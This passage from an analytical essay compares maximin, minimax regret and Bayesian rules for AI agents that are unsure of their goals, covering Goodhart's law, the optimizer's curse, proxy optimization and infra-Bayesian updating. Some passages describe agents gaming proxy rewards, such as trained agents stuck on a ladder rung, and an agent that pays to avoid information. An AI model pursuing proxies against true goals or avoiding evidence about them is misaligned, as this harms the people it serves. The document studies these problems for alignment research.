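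The theorem also doesn't specify how large the set of priors should be, though in the four-option table the choice between C and doing nothing depends on its size. An agent's preferences determine the set, unless the agent is indifferent between everything. But someone designing an agent has no existing preferences to derive the set from and must choose it on other grounds.

### What an unchosen option can do

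Minimax regret keeps full independence, but a new option can change how it ranks the old ones. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) compares it with maximin, the other worst-case rule. Both satisfy the same core axioms, including the ones about names, duplicates and dominance. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies this core along with independence for constants and the condition that new options never reorder old ones. Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the core along with full independence and a weaker condition, that a new option can reorder the old ones only if it is the single best option under some goal.

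The numbers show what that concession allows. Here only Goals 1 and 2 are possible, and the agent has to pick a single option:

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 10 | −10 | | 13 |

Without D, the agent chooses C. Adding D raises the best attainable reward under Goal 1 from 5 to 10, which adds 5 to the regret of both A and C under that goal. C's regret there rises from 2 to 7, so the agent switches to A, even though it doesn't choose D itself. If the agent can randomize, it chooses C 60% of the time and A 40% of the time when D is unavailable. When D is available, it chooses A 87% of the time, D 13% of the time, and never C.

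One defence of the switch is that D reveals more is at stake under Goal 1 than the agent had thought, and A serves Goal 1 better than C does. But the agent could only ever have gained the extra 5 by losing 10 under Goal 2. The defence is particularly awkward for a program that finds its options by searching, because a plan it considers and rejects can reverse its ranking of plans it had already examined, and anyone who can add options can use this to influence its choice.

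Comparing options two at a time stops a third from interfering, but it can produce cycles. Let X earn (0, 1, 3) under three goals, Y earn (3, 0, 1) and Z earn (1, 3, 0). When only X and Y are compared, Y's largest regret is 2 and X's is 3, so Y wins. In the same way, Z beats Y and X beats Z. An agent that would pay a little for each improvement could keep switching from X to Y to Z and back to X forever.

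*Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) unifies several axiom systems for minimax regret. It also proposes using the menu effect to identify ambiguity in an agent's behaviour, by looking for failures of the condition about added options. A Bayesian's ranking of A and C never depends on D, so an agent that switches between them when D is added isn't acting on a single prior. This interpretation doesn't make the menu effect any easier to defend as advice.

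*Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) gives some reason not to read too much into an axiom system. Changing one axiom in Stoye's characterization of minimax regret produces a rule that maximizes the smallest distance from the worst option on the menu. In the four-option table, this rule picks N. If we add an option that earns 2, 2 and −5, which is worse than C under every goal, the rule switches to C, because N is barely ahead of the worst option under Goals 1 and 2, while C is well ahead of it under all three.

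People do behave a little like this. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of one group chose a pen over $6 in cash, and 46% of another group did when the offer also included an uglier pen. Gulko and Leung also defend the rule as advice, using the example of hunters escaping a bear, who each need to outrun only the slowest hunter. An agent that is unsure of its goal is not in such a race, and it is hard to see why a useless option should affect its choice. Yet the rule's axioms are nearly the same as those for minimax regret.

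### Zero points

In Milnor's table, maximin fails the axiom that adding a constant to every score under one goal should not change the choice. Adding 10 to every score under Goal 3 in the four-option table leaves that goal's preferences the same, since an agent with that goal still prefers N to the other options by 0.1. But every option now earns at least 10 under Goal 3, so the goal no longer affects the maximin choice, which it used to decide. The lowest rewards are now 0 for A and B, 3 for C and 0.1 for N, so the agent switches from doing nothing (N) to the compromise (C).

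Subtracting 10 from Goal 1 instead makes the agent choose A, and subtracting 10 from Goal 2 makes it choose B. Moving the goals' zero points can therefore make maximin choose any of the four options, without changing the preferences that any goal implies. The other two rules still make the same choices, because every option's average changes by the same amount and regrets don't change.

Maximin has a reasonable defence when the uncertainty is about facts. Adding a constant to one column then represents a windfall, such as a payment of $1,000 if it rains. Someone who will get that payment is better protected against rain and may sensibly turn her attention to other dangers. When the uncertainty is about goals, the added 10 corresponds to nothing in the world, and the agent has changed its plan because of how somebody wrote the goal down.

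When an agent is uncertain only about facts, a single utility function supplies the scores in every column. The man with the ladder, for example, judges an injury by the same standard whether or not the ladder is sound. When the agent is uncertain about its goals, each column comes from a different reward function. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences it implies among policies (provided all policies run equally long, if the constant is added at every step). The preferences alone therefore can't determine how a 3 in one column compares with a 3 in another.

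This also undermines the weakened independence axiom, which refers to options that are equally good in every state. When goals are uncertain, there is no fact about which options those are until somebody fixes a common scale.

Puppe and Schlag show how much the axioms depend on such comparisons. In their example, every payoff a firm could receive in a recession is lower than any it could receive in a boom. The axioms for maximin then allow the firm to judge its options by the recession alone, as maximin does, but they also allow it to judge them by the boom alone. The condition about names doesn't rule this out, because no recession payoff could occur in a boom. The axioms for minimax regret similarly no longer single out that rule.

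Whether the firm's payoffs overlap is a fact about its business, but whether scores under different goals overlap depends on where someone set the zero on each goal's scale. After the shift of 10, the scores in the table run from 10 to 10.1 under Goal 3 and from 0 to 5 under the others. If no other scores are possible, the axioms permit both ordinary maximin, which selects C, and a rule based only on Goal 3, which selects N.

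### Units

All three rules depend on units. Return to the scheduling program whose user has never said what an hour of her time is worth. Suppose it is worth either $100 or $10, with equal probability, and the program can spend $40 of her money to save her an hour. It can keep score in dollars or in hours:

| Gain from paying | Her hour is worth $100 | Her hour is worth $10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
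| In dollars | +60 | −30 | +15 |
| In hours | +0.6 | −3 | −1.2 |

Both rows have the same candidate goals and probabilities, but a Bayesian program pays if it keeps score in dollars and doesn't if it keeps score in hours. The minimax regret choice also changes with the unit if the only options are to pay or not pay. In dollars, the maximum regret is 30 for paying and 60 for not paying. In hours, it is 3 for paying and 0.6 for not paying.

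The right scale depends on why the program is unsure. If it doesn't know how busy she is, dollars are the better unit, because a dollar probably means about the same to her whether or not she is busy. If it doesn't know how rich she is, an hour is the steadier measure. The program can learn what an hour is worth to her in dollars from her choices between money and time, but those choices can't show whether the value comes from how busy she is or how rich she is.

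Maximin declines to pay in both rows, because not paying scores zero on either scale. In other cases, rescaling can change maximin's choice, and can move it in the opposite direction from the other rules. In the earlier choice between A and B, Goals 1 and 2 are equally likely and both worst-case rules toss a fair coin. If the scores under Goal 1 are multiplied by four, the Bayesian always chooses A, and the minimax regret agent chooses it 80% of the time, since a mistake under Goal 1 now counts for more. The maximin agent chooses A only 20% of the time, because a 20% chance of scoring 20 is enough to make its expected score under Goal 1 equal to its expected score under Goal 2.

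### Can a normalisation fix the scale?

One proposal is to give the status quo a score of zero under every candidate goal. If N is the status quo in the four-option table, each of the other options scores −0.1 under Goal 3, so maximin chooses N. On this scale, a maximin agent rejects any action with a negative expected score under even one candidate goal. That may suit a designer who mainly wants the agent to do no harm. But if the set contains a goal and its reverse, the agent can't do better under one without doing worse under the other. The designer also has to define the status quo, and for a program that people already rely on, switching off is quite different from carrying on as usual.

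Fixing the zero point of each goal's utility scale does not fix its units, which still determine how an agent divides its efforts when it can make gains under several goals at once.

The other common proposal stretches every goal's scores to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, which is also the scale behind Turner's proportional regret. The table then looks like this:

| Option | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
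|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C (compromise) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| N (do nothing) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

The best attainable score is now 1 under every goal, so maximin and minimax regret become the same rule. If the agent must pick one option, it does nothing. If it can randomize, it chooses C about 62% of the time and N the rest. Minimax regret used to choose C, but its choice changed because Goal 3, under which the options differed by only 0.1, now counts as much as goals under which they differed by 5. This change is a correction if the 0.1 was an accident of notation and a mistake if little really is at stake under Goal 3, but the scores don't show which is the case.

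Stretching the scores also makes the other rules menu-dependent. Suppose the menu contains only A and C from the earlier example, and a Bayesian gives Goal 1 a probability of 0.49 and Goal 2 a probability of 0.51. On the stretched scale, A scores 1 under Goal 1 and 0 under Goal 2, and C scores the reverse, so C averages 0.51 and A averages 0.49. Adding D widens both ranges. C still averages 0.51, but A now averages 0.53, so the Bayesian switches from C to A because of an option she doesn't choose. A designer could avoid this by taking each range over all conceivable outcomes, but then the scale would depend on outcomes that no option can bring about.

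Choosing a normalisation means deciding how much influence each goal should have. A designer will often do better to decide this directly, by asking the people the agent serves how bad one kind of mistake would be compared with another. Their answers give a common unit for regrets, but not the common zero that maximin also needs.

### Harsanyi and Rawls

The best-known dispute about maximin concerns justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know which place in it they would occupy. They wouldn't know their own idea of a good life either, so they would face a strong form of goal uncertainty. Rawls thought they would reason much as maximin recommends and choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi had argued since the 1950s that they should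 instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose whatever gives the highest average utility.

In 1975 Harsanyi replied to Rawls with the case of a New Yorker who has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. He must fly to Chicago to take the better job, and the plane might crash. Under maximin he should take the bad job however unlikely a crash is, which Harsanyi thought plainly irrational.

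Rawls defended maximin only where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The New Yorker's choice doesn't fit, because the New Yorker has good statistics on plane crashes and cares a great deal about the better job. Rawls also wouldn't have recommended doing nothing in the four-option table, where the guaranteed minimum is 0.1 and the agent has every reason to want 3. A Bayesian can add that when people do care little about further gains and dread the worst outcomes, their utilities already reflect this, so averaging will often lead to the same cautious choice. This reply has less force if the dreaded outcome gets a very small probability that nobody has good reason to trust.

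Rawls and Harsanyi both needed a common scale for comparing people, and neither derived it from axioms about rational choice. Rawls compared people's positions by primary goods, his term for things such as income and basic liberties that people want whatever else they want. Harsanyi held that we can compare one person's utility with another's by imagining ourselves in each person's place.

Harsanyi's equal chances also avoid the fault that Milnor's table lists for equal chances in general, because a society has a natural list of positions, one for each person, while nobody has a comparable way to count the goals an agent might have.

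## Where errors in a goal come from

Planning as if against an opponent makes sense if the errors in an agent's goal depend on its plan, as a real opponent's moves would. Whether they do depends on how the errors arise, which neither the minimax theorem nor the axioms cover.

Suppose a shopping program has to buy a kettle and judges kettles by their review scores. A seller who learns how the program ranks its options may pay for fake reviews. He is a real opponent who reacts to the program's plan. Even if every reviewer is honest, luck will push some scores too high, and a program that picks the highest score will tend to pick one of those. Nobody is reacting to the plan in this case, but the errors still influence which plan the program chooses. The program may also not know whether its user cares more about speed or about noise. This is plain ignorance, since her preference existed before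 the search began and doesn't change with the kettle the program picks.

Only the seller resembles the imagined opponent, and only loosely, because he wants to sell kettles, not harm the program. He stops buying reviews once they cost more than they bring in, and he doesn't mind if his kettle is good. Most people who might tamper with an agent's reward signal also want something in particular, and an agent that knows what it is can usually do better by preparing for that than for the worst.

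### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the bias that arises when the reviews are honest. Its simplest example has two options with the same true value. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say one point. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so someone who takes the option with the higher estimate overestimates its value by half a point on average, although neither estimate is biased by itself. With ten such options, the average overestimate is 0.998 points, because all ten estimates are too low only once in 1,024 times. An opponent who could set every error would produce an overestimate of one point, so with enough options, chance produces almost as large an overestimate.

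If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations for two equally good options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The proof that it can't be negative is short. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*}-\mu_{i^*}\;\ge\;V_{i^*}-\mu_j\;\ge\;V_j-\mu_j$$

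The first step holds because no option is truly better than $j$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages at least zero.

The bias shrinks when the options' true values differ. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 and a 73% chance of choosing the best one. (They first reported an overestimate of 0.22 because of an error in their simulation.) The bias also shrinks when the estimates share their errors. If all the estimates are off by the same amount in the same direction, choosing among them adds no bias.

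An agent can overestimate an option's value without losing anything by choosing it. When the options are equally good, the chooser will be disappointed, but she couldn't have chosen better. A statistician's blog post, also called *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), stresses that the naive estimate is too optimistic but the decision need not be bad. Selecting among equally reliable estimates makes the agent expect too much, but it doesn't reduce what the agent earns the way a maximin opponent does.

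Picking the option with the highest estimate can lead to the wrong choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of how many coins it holds. The first label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who takes that box gets 45 coins instead of 50.

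Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. Suppose the chooser's prior is that a box holds about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. If she treats the errors as roughly normal, she should expect about 49 coins from the box labeled 60, so she takes the certain 50. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a fixed true value, but she knows only the estimate, so she needs the average true value given the estimates. If her prior is right and she ranks the boxes by that average, she has no reason to expect disappointment from the top one, however many boxes she considers.

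The remedy depends on the prior. If she thought the contents varied with a standard deviation of 10, she would expect 54 coins from the uncertain box and take it. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) questions where such probabilities come from and offers a worst-case method that doesn't need them. The chooser sets a minimum she will accept and picks the option that can withstand the largest errors and still meet it. An option's robustness is the gap between its estimate and that minimum, divided by the scale of its error. If she needs 46 coins and uses the number of sides on the dice as the scale (1 for the exact box), the exact box scores 4 and the box labeled 60 scores 0.7. If she needs 55, the exact box falls short and she takes the other. She no longer needs a prior, but she has to justify the minimum and the error scales.

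### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes Goodhart's wording and distinguishes several ways this happens. One cause is the optimizer's curse, in which an agent that maximizes a proxy reward tends to select the actions that the proxy overrates.

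Whether maximizing a proxy does harm or merely disappoints depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and show that harm is more likely when the error distribution has long tails. The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 research programme, gives an example in which the typical size of the error varies from action to action. In that example, actions with very high proxy scores have a lower expected true value than actions with moderately high scores, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good action. A Bayesian agent that knew this would avoid the actions with the highest scores without treating its uncertainty as an adversary.

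Harm can also come from what the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled the world as a list of features that compete for limited resources, with a proxy that counts only some of them. They proved that if an agent raises the proxy as high as it can go, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the agent could reduce it to free resources for a feature the proxy counts.

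Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the model with two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True value is $x+y$, neither feature can go below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x+2^y\le 20$. Suppose both features start at 3, for a value of 6, and the proxy counts only happiness. The agent raises happiness to 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, the same level an opponent in charge of beauty would have chosen, so the value falls to 4.25.

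Neth nevertheless thinks that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell overstate their case when they claim that overoptimization is guaranteed under a technical condition called compactness. He objects that the harm follows only if the omitted features can fall far enough. A world that starts at 2 and 2 has a value of 4, so it gains from the same process. The condition also excludes any true utility function that limits how bad things can get, though proxies can fail under those too. He proposes instead the condition that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. This is plausible for many things people care about, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. The result also concerns only the end point of optimization and does not establish how soon the harm begins.

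The basic model contains no uncertainty, but it is easy to add some. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that beauty matters. The Bayesian rule leads to 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. If beauty does matter, that world is worth 6.47, against a possible 6.64. Minimax regret gives a similar result, 3.88 and 2.40. Plain maximin leads to no beauty at all, because a world never scores lower under the goal that counts beauty than under the goal that ignores it, so the opponent always picks the second. (If each goal's scores start from zero at the status quo of 3 and 3, maximin keeps beauty at 3.)

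Averaging stops protecting beauty once the probability that it matters falls below about 5%. If beauty isn't on the agent's list of things that might matter, none of the three rules protects it, because the opponent can only choose from the same list.

### A small error with no opponent

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage an innocent mistake can do. Its agent moves among three states. It earns nothing in the first, loses 1 in the second and earns a large reward, say 100, in the third. It can reach the third state only through the second, and afterwards it returns to the first. An attempt to leave the first state rarely succeeds, say one time in a hundred. The best policy is to always try to move on, which earns an average of 0.97 per step with these numbers.

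Suppose the proxy gives the second state a score of 5 when its true reward is −1. Staying there earns 5 per step under the proxy, while moving on earns only 1.03. The agent therefore stays forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible. With these numbers, any proxy score above 0.99 for that state would have the same effect.

It is easy to mistake a step toward a goal for the goal itself, because people value both. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may conclude that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can reward a state for what people expect to follow from it. They cite agents trained on learned rewards in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Their theorem about severe harm covers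 only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in.

Suppose the agent had considered both −1 and 5 possible for the second state. Under maximin it would have moved on, since that guarantees 0.97 and staying might earn −1. Under minimax regret it would have committed to staying with a probability of about two thirds, because moving on might mean missing the 5. A Bayesian agent would have moved on if it gave the proxy less than about a one-in-three chance of being right. Maximin gets this case right and the case of happiness and beauty wrong, though neither involves an opponent. A Bayesian agent does well in both cases if it has a fair idea of what mistake the proxy might contain.

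### Armstrong's robot

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that an agent should average over its possible goals even when the result looks like a Goodhart failure. In his main example, a robot can stand on a left square, a right square or the one between them. One possible goal awards a point for each turn on the left, and the other does the same for the right. The robot gives the first goal a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%, and it can't learn any more about which is correct. Under this Bayesian averaging, it goes left and stays there, just as it would if it ignored the second goal.

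Armstrong argues that people devoted to either goal would have accepted this in advance, if they had to agree on a policy before knowing which goal would be likelier. Over 100 turns, a robot that always serves the likelier goal gives each person an even chance of about 100 points, for an expected score of about 50. A robot that shuttles between the squares gives each of them less, because it scores nothing while it crosses the middle. Both people therefore prefer the robot that serves only the likelier goal, and the one whose goal turns out less likely objects only after learning the probabilities.

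A maximin robot would toss a coin and stay on whichever side came up, which also gives each person 50. With probabilities this close, tossing the coin lowers the average score by only 0.1 points. If the probabilities were 90% and 10%, it would lower the average score by 40.

The bargain is fair only if each goal had an equal chance of being the likelier one, and Armstrong points out that this is often untrue. Designers tend to write down simple goals, while the true goal is probably complicated. If the prior favours simplicity, the true goal will get too little probability, and it may not even be among the goals the agent considers. Armstrong considers this the most important problem to solve. The best remedy is to raise the true goal's probability, and he accepts forcing the agent to be fairer between goals as a second best.

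The bargain also fails when one goal is much easier than the other. If the robot could earn 10 points per turn on the left and only 1 on the right, it would go left even if the right-hand goal had a probability of 0.9. Rescaling the goals removes this problem but requires choosing a normalisation.

With diminishing returns, where each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, a robot that follows the Bayesian rule keeps returning to both squares. Armstrong suspects that much of the fear of Goodhart's law comes from people leaving the diminishing returns in their values out of the goals they write down. They know that twice as much friendship and no fun would be a bad trade, but it would be fine under their written goals. When the candidate goals include diminishing returns, averaging them produces a compromise without an opponent. A square that served both goals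 would have a similar effect. If it earned 0.7 under one goal and 0.5 under the other, the robot would go there, because the average of 0.6 is higher than 0.501.

### Turning pessimism into a prior

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2021) takes the argument further. A designer who would rather maximize the minimum of several goals than their average needs a reason to think that the average will fail. That reason is information about the goals, so she can build it into the average and weigh it against everything else. Suppose she fears that one feature out of a million is indispensable, but she doesn't know which. Taking the minimum treats all million as indispensable, while the average treats the loss of any one feature as a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, which is what she believes. Armstrong concedes that he hasn't fully proved the general claim,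 and that a minimum might be safer in practice if people are bad at writing down their own preferences.

Armstrong reasons the same way about Goodhart's law. Suppose that maximizing a proxy $U$ eventually ruins the true goal $V$. *The reverse Goodhart problem* points out that $2U-V$ is also a possible goal, and that maximizing $U$ serves it better than the proxy would suggest. So anyone who expects proxies to do harm already believes something specific about the true goal. *All I know is Goodhart* shows how this belief can affect an agent's choice. If the agent thinks that errors in opposite directions are equally likely, they cancel and it maximizes the proxy. If it knows that maximizing the proxy would do worse by the true goal than some default policy, the errors no longer cancel and its choice can change. A reader's comment there objects that the agent may switch to a very different policy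 that scores nearly as well on the proxy, and that what it knows about the first policy may be little evidence about the second.

The best reply to Armstrong comes from a comment on his 2021 post, about driving across ground where an enemy has laid landmines. The driver knows how many mines there are and that the enemy wants her to hit one, but she can't predict where he put them. According to the comment, she has to work out the worst distribution of mines, because the enemy will have chosen it. Suppose there are two roads and one mine, which explodes half the time. If she always takes the same road and the enemy knows her habits, she has a 50% chance of being blown up. If she tosses a coin to choose the road, she has a 25% chance.

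This is a weaker counterexample than it seems. Knowing that she has an enemy gives the driver good reason to believe the worst-case distribution, although she has to solve a game to find it. But averaging gives her no reason to toss a coin, because a Bayesian never gains from randomizing. She may always go left, and an enemy who learns this will mine that road. For goals, the reply applies where somebody like the kettle seller helped cause the errors. It doesn't apply to the user's unspoken feelings about noise, which don't change in response to the program's plan.

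### A bounded adversary or a better prior

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, has argued for assuming an adversary even when no real one exists. In his view, averaging over possible goals moves the problem from specifying the goal to specifying the probabilities, and an agent that searches hard will exploit a mistake in the probabilities much as it would a mistake in the goal. He suggests assuming instead that an adversary has limited power to deceive the agent about its goal. Quantilizers come with a guarantee against this kind of adversary.

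One reader objected that describing the right class of adversaries is probably no easier than describing the right class of goals. The objection is partly right, because someone still has to choose the adversary's budget and the distribution of trusted actions. But mistakes in those choices can have different consequences from mistakes about the goals. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the quantilizer guaranteed a net score of 0.8 when hidden harm averaged 0.02 across the trusted distribution. If the true average is 0.04, the guarantee falls to 0.7. A mistaken prior gives no such guarantee, since the search may select the plan about which the prior is most wrong.

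Demski (2019) argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that averaging over possible goals works only if the agent's estimates are calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve them by systematically moving them up or down. Bayesian learning generally guarantees this only if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Even then, the agent may ignore the true goal if its probability is below one half. Suppose the true goal has a probability of 0.4 and the other goals share the remaining 0.6. A plan worth 1 under all the others and nothing under the true goal averages 0.6, which beats a compromise worth 0.55 under every goal. Armstrong replied that this can happen only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If losing something vital would be a huge loss under that goal, averaging will protect it. He is right, provided the designer knew to give the goal that shape.

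An agent that ranks plans by the correct Bayesian averages doesn't need an adversary to handle selection, because searching more widely doesn't lead to predictable disappointment. Plain ignorance doesn't call for an adversary either. But the averages are hard to get right. The *AISC team report* notes that an agent with mistaken beliefs is again maximizing a proxy, its own average, so Goodhart's law applies one level up. Adding a prior over priors only moves the problem up another level.

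The further an agent searches, the more such a mistake makes it overestimate what it finds. Suppose that true values and the errors in the agent's estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. The agent should then halve an estimate's distance from the average, but if it thinks true values have a standard deviation of 2, it will reduce that distance by only a fifth. For an option that it estimates at 3 above average, it will expect 2.4 instead of 1.5, so it would wrongly turn down a certain 2. For an option that it estimates at 10 above average, it will expect 8 instead of 5.

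Treating uncertainty about the goal as an adversary is most useful as a guard against errors in the agent's own probabilities, and the range of goals the adversary can choose from should match how large those errors could be. For plans similar to ones people have often tried, experience limits how much harm could have gone unnoticed, so a carefully built average over possible goals deserves more trust than a worst case. When a strange plan scores highest out of millions, the designer has little evidence about what the proxy missed, so it is reasonable to prepare for an error where it would do the most harm. The way these errors arise gives no reason to assume an adversary that can pick any goal, however ordinary the plan.

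## Results on agents that can learn their goal

Many agents receive evidence about their goals while they work, such as when a user corrects them or chooses one of their suggestions over another. Planning against an imagined opponent can make this evidence useful, useless or unwelcome, depending on when the opponent moves.

### A signal that is right three times in four

This example uses options A, B and C from the earlier table, with only Goals 1 and 2 possible. A earns 5 under Goal 1 and 0 under Goal 2, B earns 0 under Goal 1 and 5 under Goal 2, and C earns 3 under both. Before choosing, the agent sees a signal that indicates the true goal 75% of the time.

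Without the signal, a maximin agent picks C and gets 3. An agent that follows the signal takes A when the signal indicates Goal 1 and B when it indicates Goal 2. Whichever goal is true, this agent earns 5 with probability 3/4, so its expected payoff is 3.75. No policy guarantees a higher expected payoff. A maximin agent that chooses its whole policy in advance will therefore plan to follow the signal, and it needs no prior over goals to do so.

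Suppose the signal then indicates Goal 1 and the agent applies maximin again. The signal is sometimes wrong, so Goal 2 is still possible, and A would earn nothing under it. C still guarantees 3, so the agent abandons its plan and takes C. It would do the same if the signal indicated Goal 2, so it always ends up with 3 and gains nothing from the signal.

The plan fails because recomputing gives the opponent another move. When the agent plans in advance, the opponent has to pick one goal before the signal arrives. If it picks Goal 2, the signal will probably indicate Goal 2 and the agent will do well. When the agent recomputes after the signal, the opponent can pick whichever goal the signal did not indicate, so the agent plans as if the signal were always wrong.

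A smaller uncertainty set can prevent this. Suppose the opponent must choose a prior that gives each goal a probability of at least one third, and the agent updates every such prior by Bayes' rule. After the signal indicates Goal 1, every updated prior gives that goal a probability of at least 0.6, so A averages at least 3 and the agent can keep to its plan. If the minimum probability is only 0.3, the updated probability can be as low as 0.56, which lowers A's worst average to 2.8, and the agent goes back to C.

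An agent that foresees its own change of plan may refuse free information. For example, a sealed device could read the signal and carry out A or B accordingly. If the agent leaves the device alone, it expects 3.75 under either goal. If it opens the device and learns from the signal that A is coming, it will override the choice and guard against Goal 2 by switching to C, which earns only 3. It therefore prefers not to look, and would give up as much as 0.75 to keep the device sealed.

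A Bayesian agent that thinks the two goals equally likely doesn't have this problem. After a signal for Goal 1, it gives that goal a probability of 0.75, so A's average reward is 3.75 and the agent takes A as planned. A plan's average reward is a sum with one term for each signal, so the best plan consists of the best choice after each signal. This agent would never give up reward to keep the device sealed, because it could read the signal and leave the device alone. If it instead started with a probability of 0.9 for Goal 1, it would ignore the signal and always take A, but it would have planned to do that from the start.

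Learning also limits Armstrong's defence of averaging, which assumed that the robot could learn nothing more about its goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that when an agent can learn more, maximizing a fixed average of the candidate rewards is almost always worse. In the example, the fixed average of Goals 1 and 2 favours C, which earns 3 instead of 3.75. Armstrong's robot would lose more, since a 75% signal before it set off would raise its expected score from about 50 points to about 75. Armstrong agreed that treating a learning problem as if nothing could be learned leads to mistakes. A Bayesian agent can avoid this mistake by averaging over whole policies, including those that respond to the signal.

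### Keeping to a plan made in advance

A maximin agent can secure the 3.75 by choosing a policy once and keeping to it, but its choice after one signal then depends on what it could have done after the other. Suppose only C is available when the signal indicates Goal 2. Taking A when the signal indicates Goal 1, and C otherwise, would yield an expected 4.5 if Goal 1 is true but only 2.25 if Goal 2 is. Always taking C guarantees 3, so the agent plans to do that. When the signal indicates Goal 1, the agent has the same three options and the same evidence as before, but it now chooses C instead of A. A Bayesian that initially thought the goals equally likely would choose A in both cases.

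Commitment also weakens the protection that made maximin attractive. The signal example comes from a proposal for cautious agents that do no worse than the status quo under any candidate goal, given everything their designers know. An agent that follows the signal gives up this kind of protection whichever signal arrives. When it takes A, it earns 0 under Goal 2, which may be the true goal, while C would have earned 3. The guarantee of 3.75 is an average over the possible signals. To keep the protection under every goal after the signal arrives, the agent must treat the signal as part of what it already knows, and then it can't use the signal to learn.

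The agent must also know how the signal depends on the goal. Following the signal beats C only if the signal is right more than 60% of the time. If its reliability could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, the opponent will choose 50%. Following the signal is then worth only 2.5, so the agent will stay with C.

### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent can keep to a plan only if it remembers the reward it could have expected if events had gone differently. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, builds this memory into how an agent updates its beliefs.

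In ordinary Bayesian learning, each hypothesis must assign a probability to everything the agent might observe, and the usual guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is true. An agent that lives among people and other programs can't model them all completely and accurately, so infra-Bayesian theory allows hypotheses to be incomplete. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second digit in a sequence comes from a coin with a certain bias and leave the remaining digits open. The agent has an ordinary prior over such hypotheses. It scores a policy under each hypothesis by the worst result that the hypothesis allows, then averages these scores using the prior.

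In the four-option table, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.98 to the true goal being either Goal 1 or Goal 2, with no separate probabilities for the two, and 0.02 to it being Goal 3. Then C scores $0.98\times 3=2.94$, doing nothing (N) scores 0.1, and A and B score 0, so the agent takes C. Unlike under plain maximin, Goal 3 has a weight of only 2% in the score.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the update rule and the first working agent that uses it. For each possibility the opponent may choose, the agent stores a weight $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. The weight is the probability of the observed evidence under that possibility. The offset is the expected reward from the cases the evidence has ruled out. An option worth $V$ under that possibility then scores $\lambda V+b$,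 and the opponent picks the possibility with the lowest score.

If we treat the goal as a hidden fact about the world, the rule works as follows after the signal names Goal 1:

| Opponent's choice | Weight $\lambda$ | Offset $b$ | Score of A | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Goal 2 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Lowest score | | | 3.75 | 2.25 |

The offset for Goal 2 is 3.75 because, if Goal 2 were true, the signal would have named it 75% of the time, and the agent would then have earned 5 by taking B. With this offset, A's lowest score is higher than B's, so the agent keeps to its plan. The full rule also rescales the scores, which doesn't affect the choice. When the hypotheses leave the opponent nothing to choose, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

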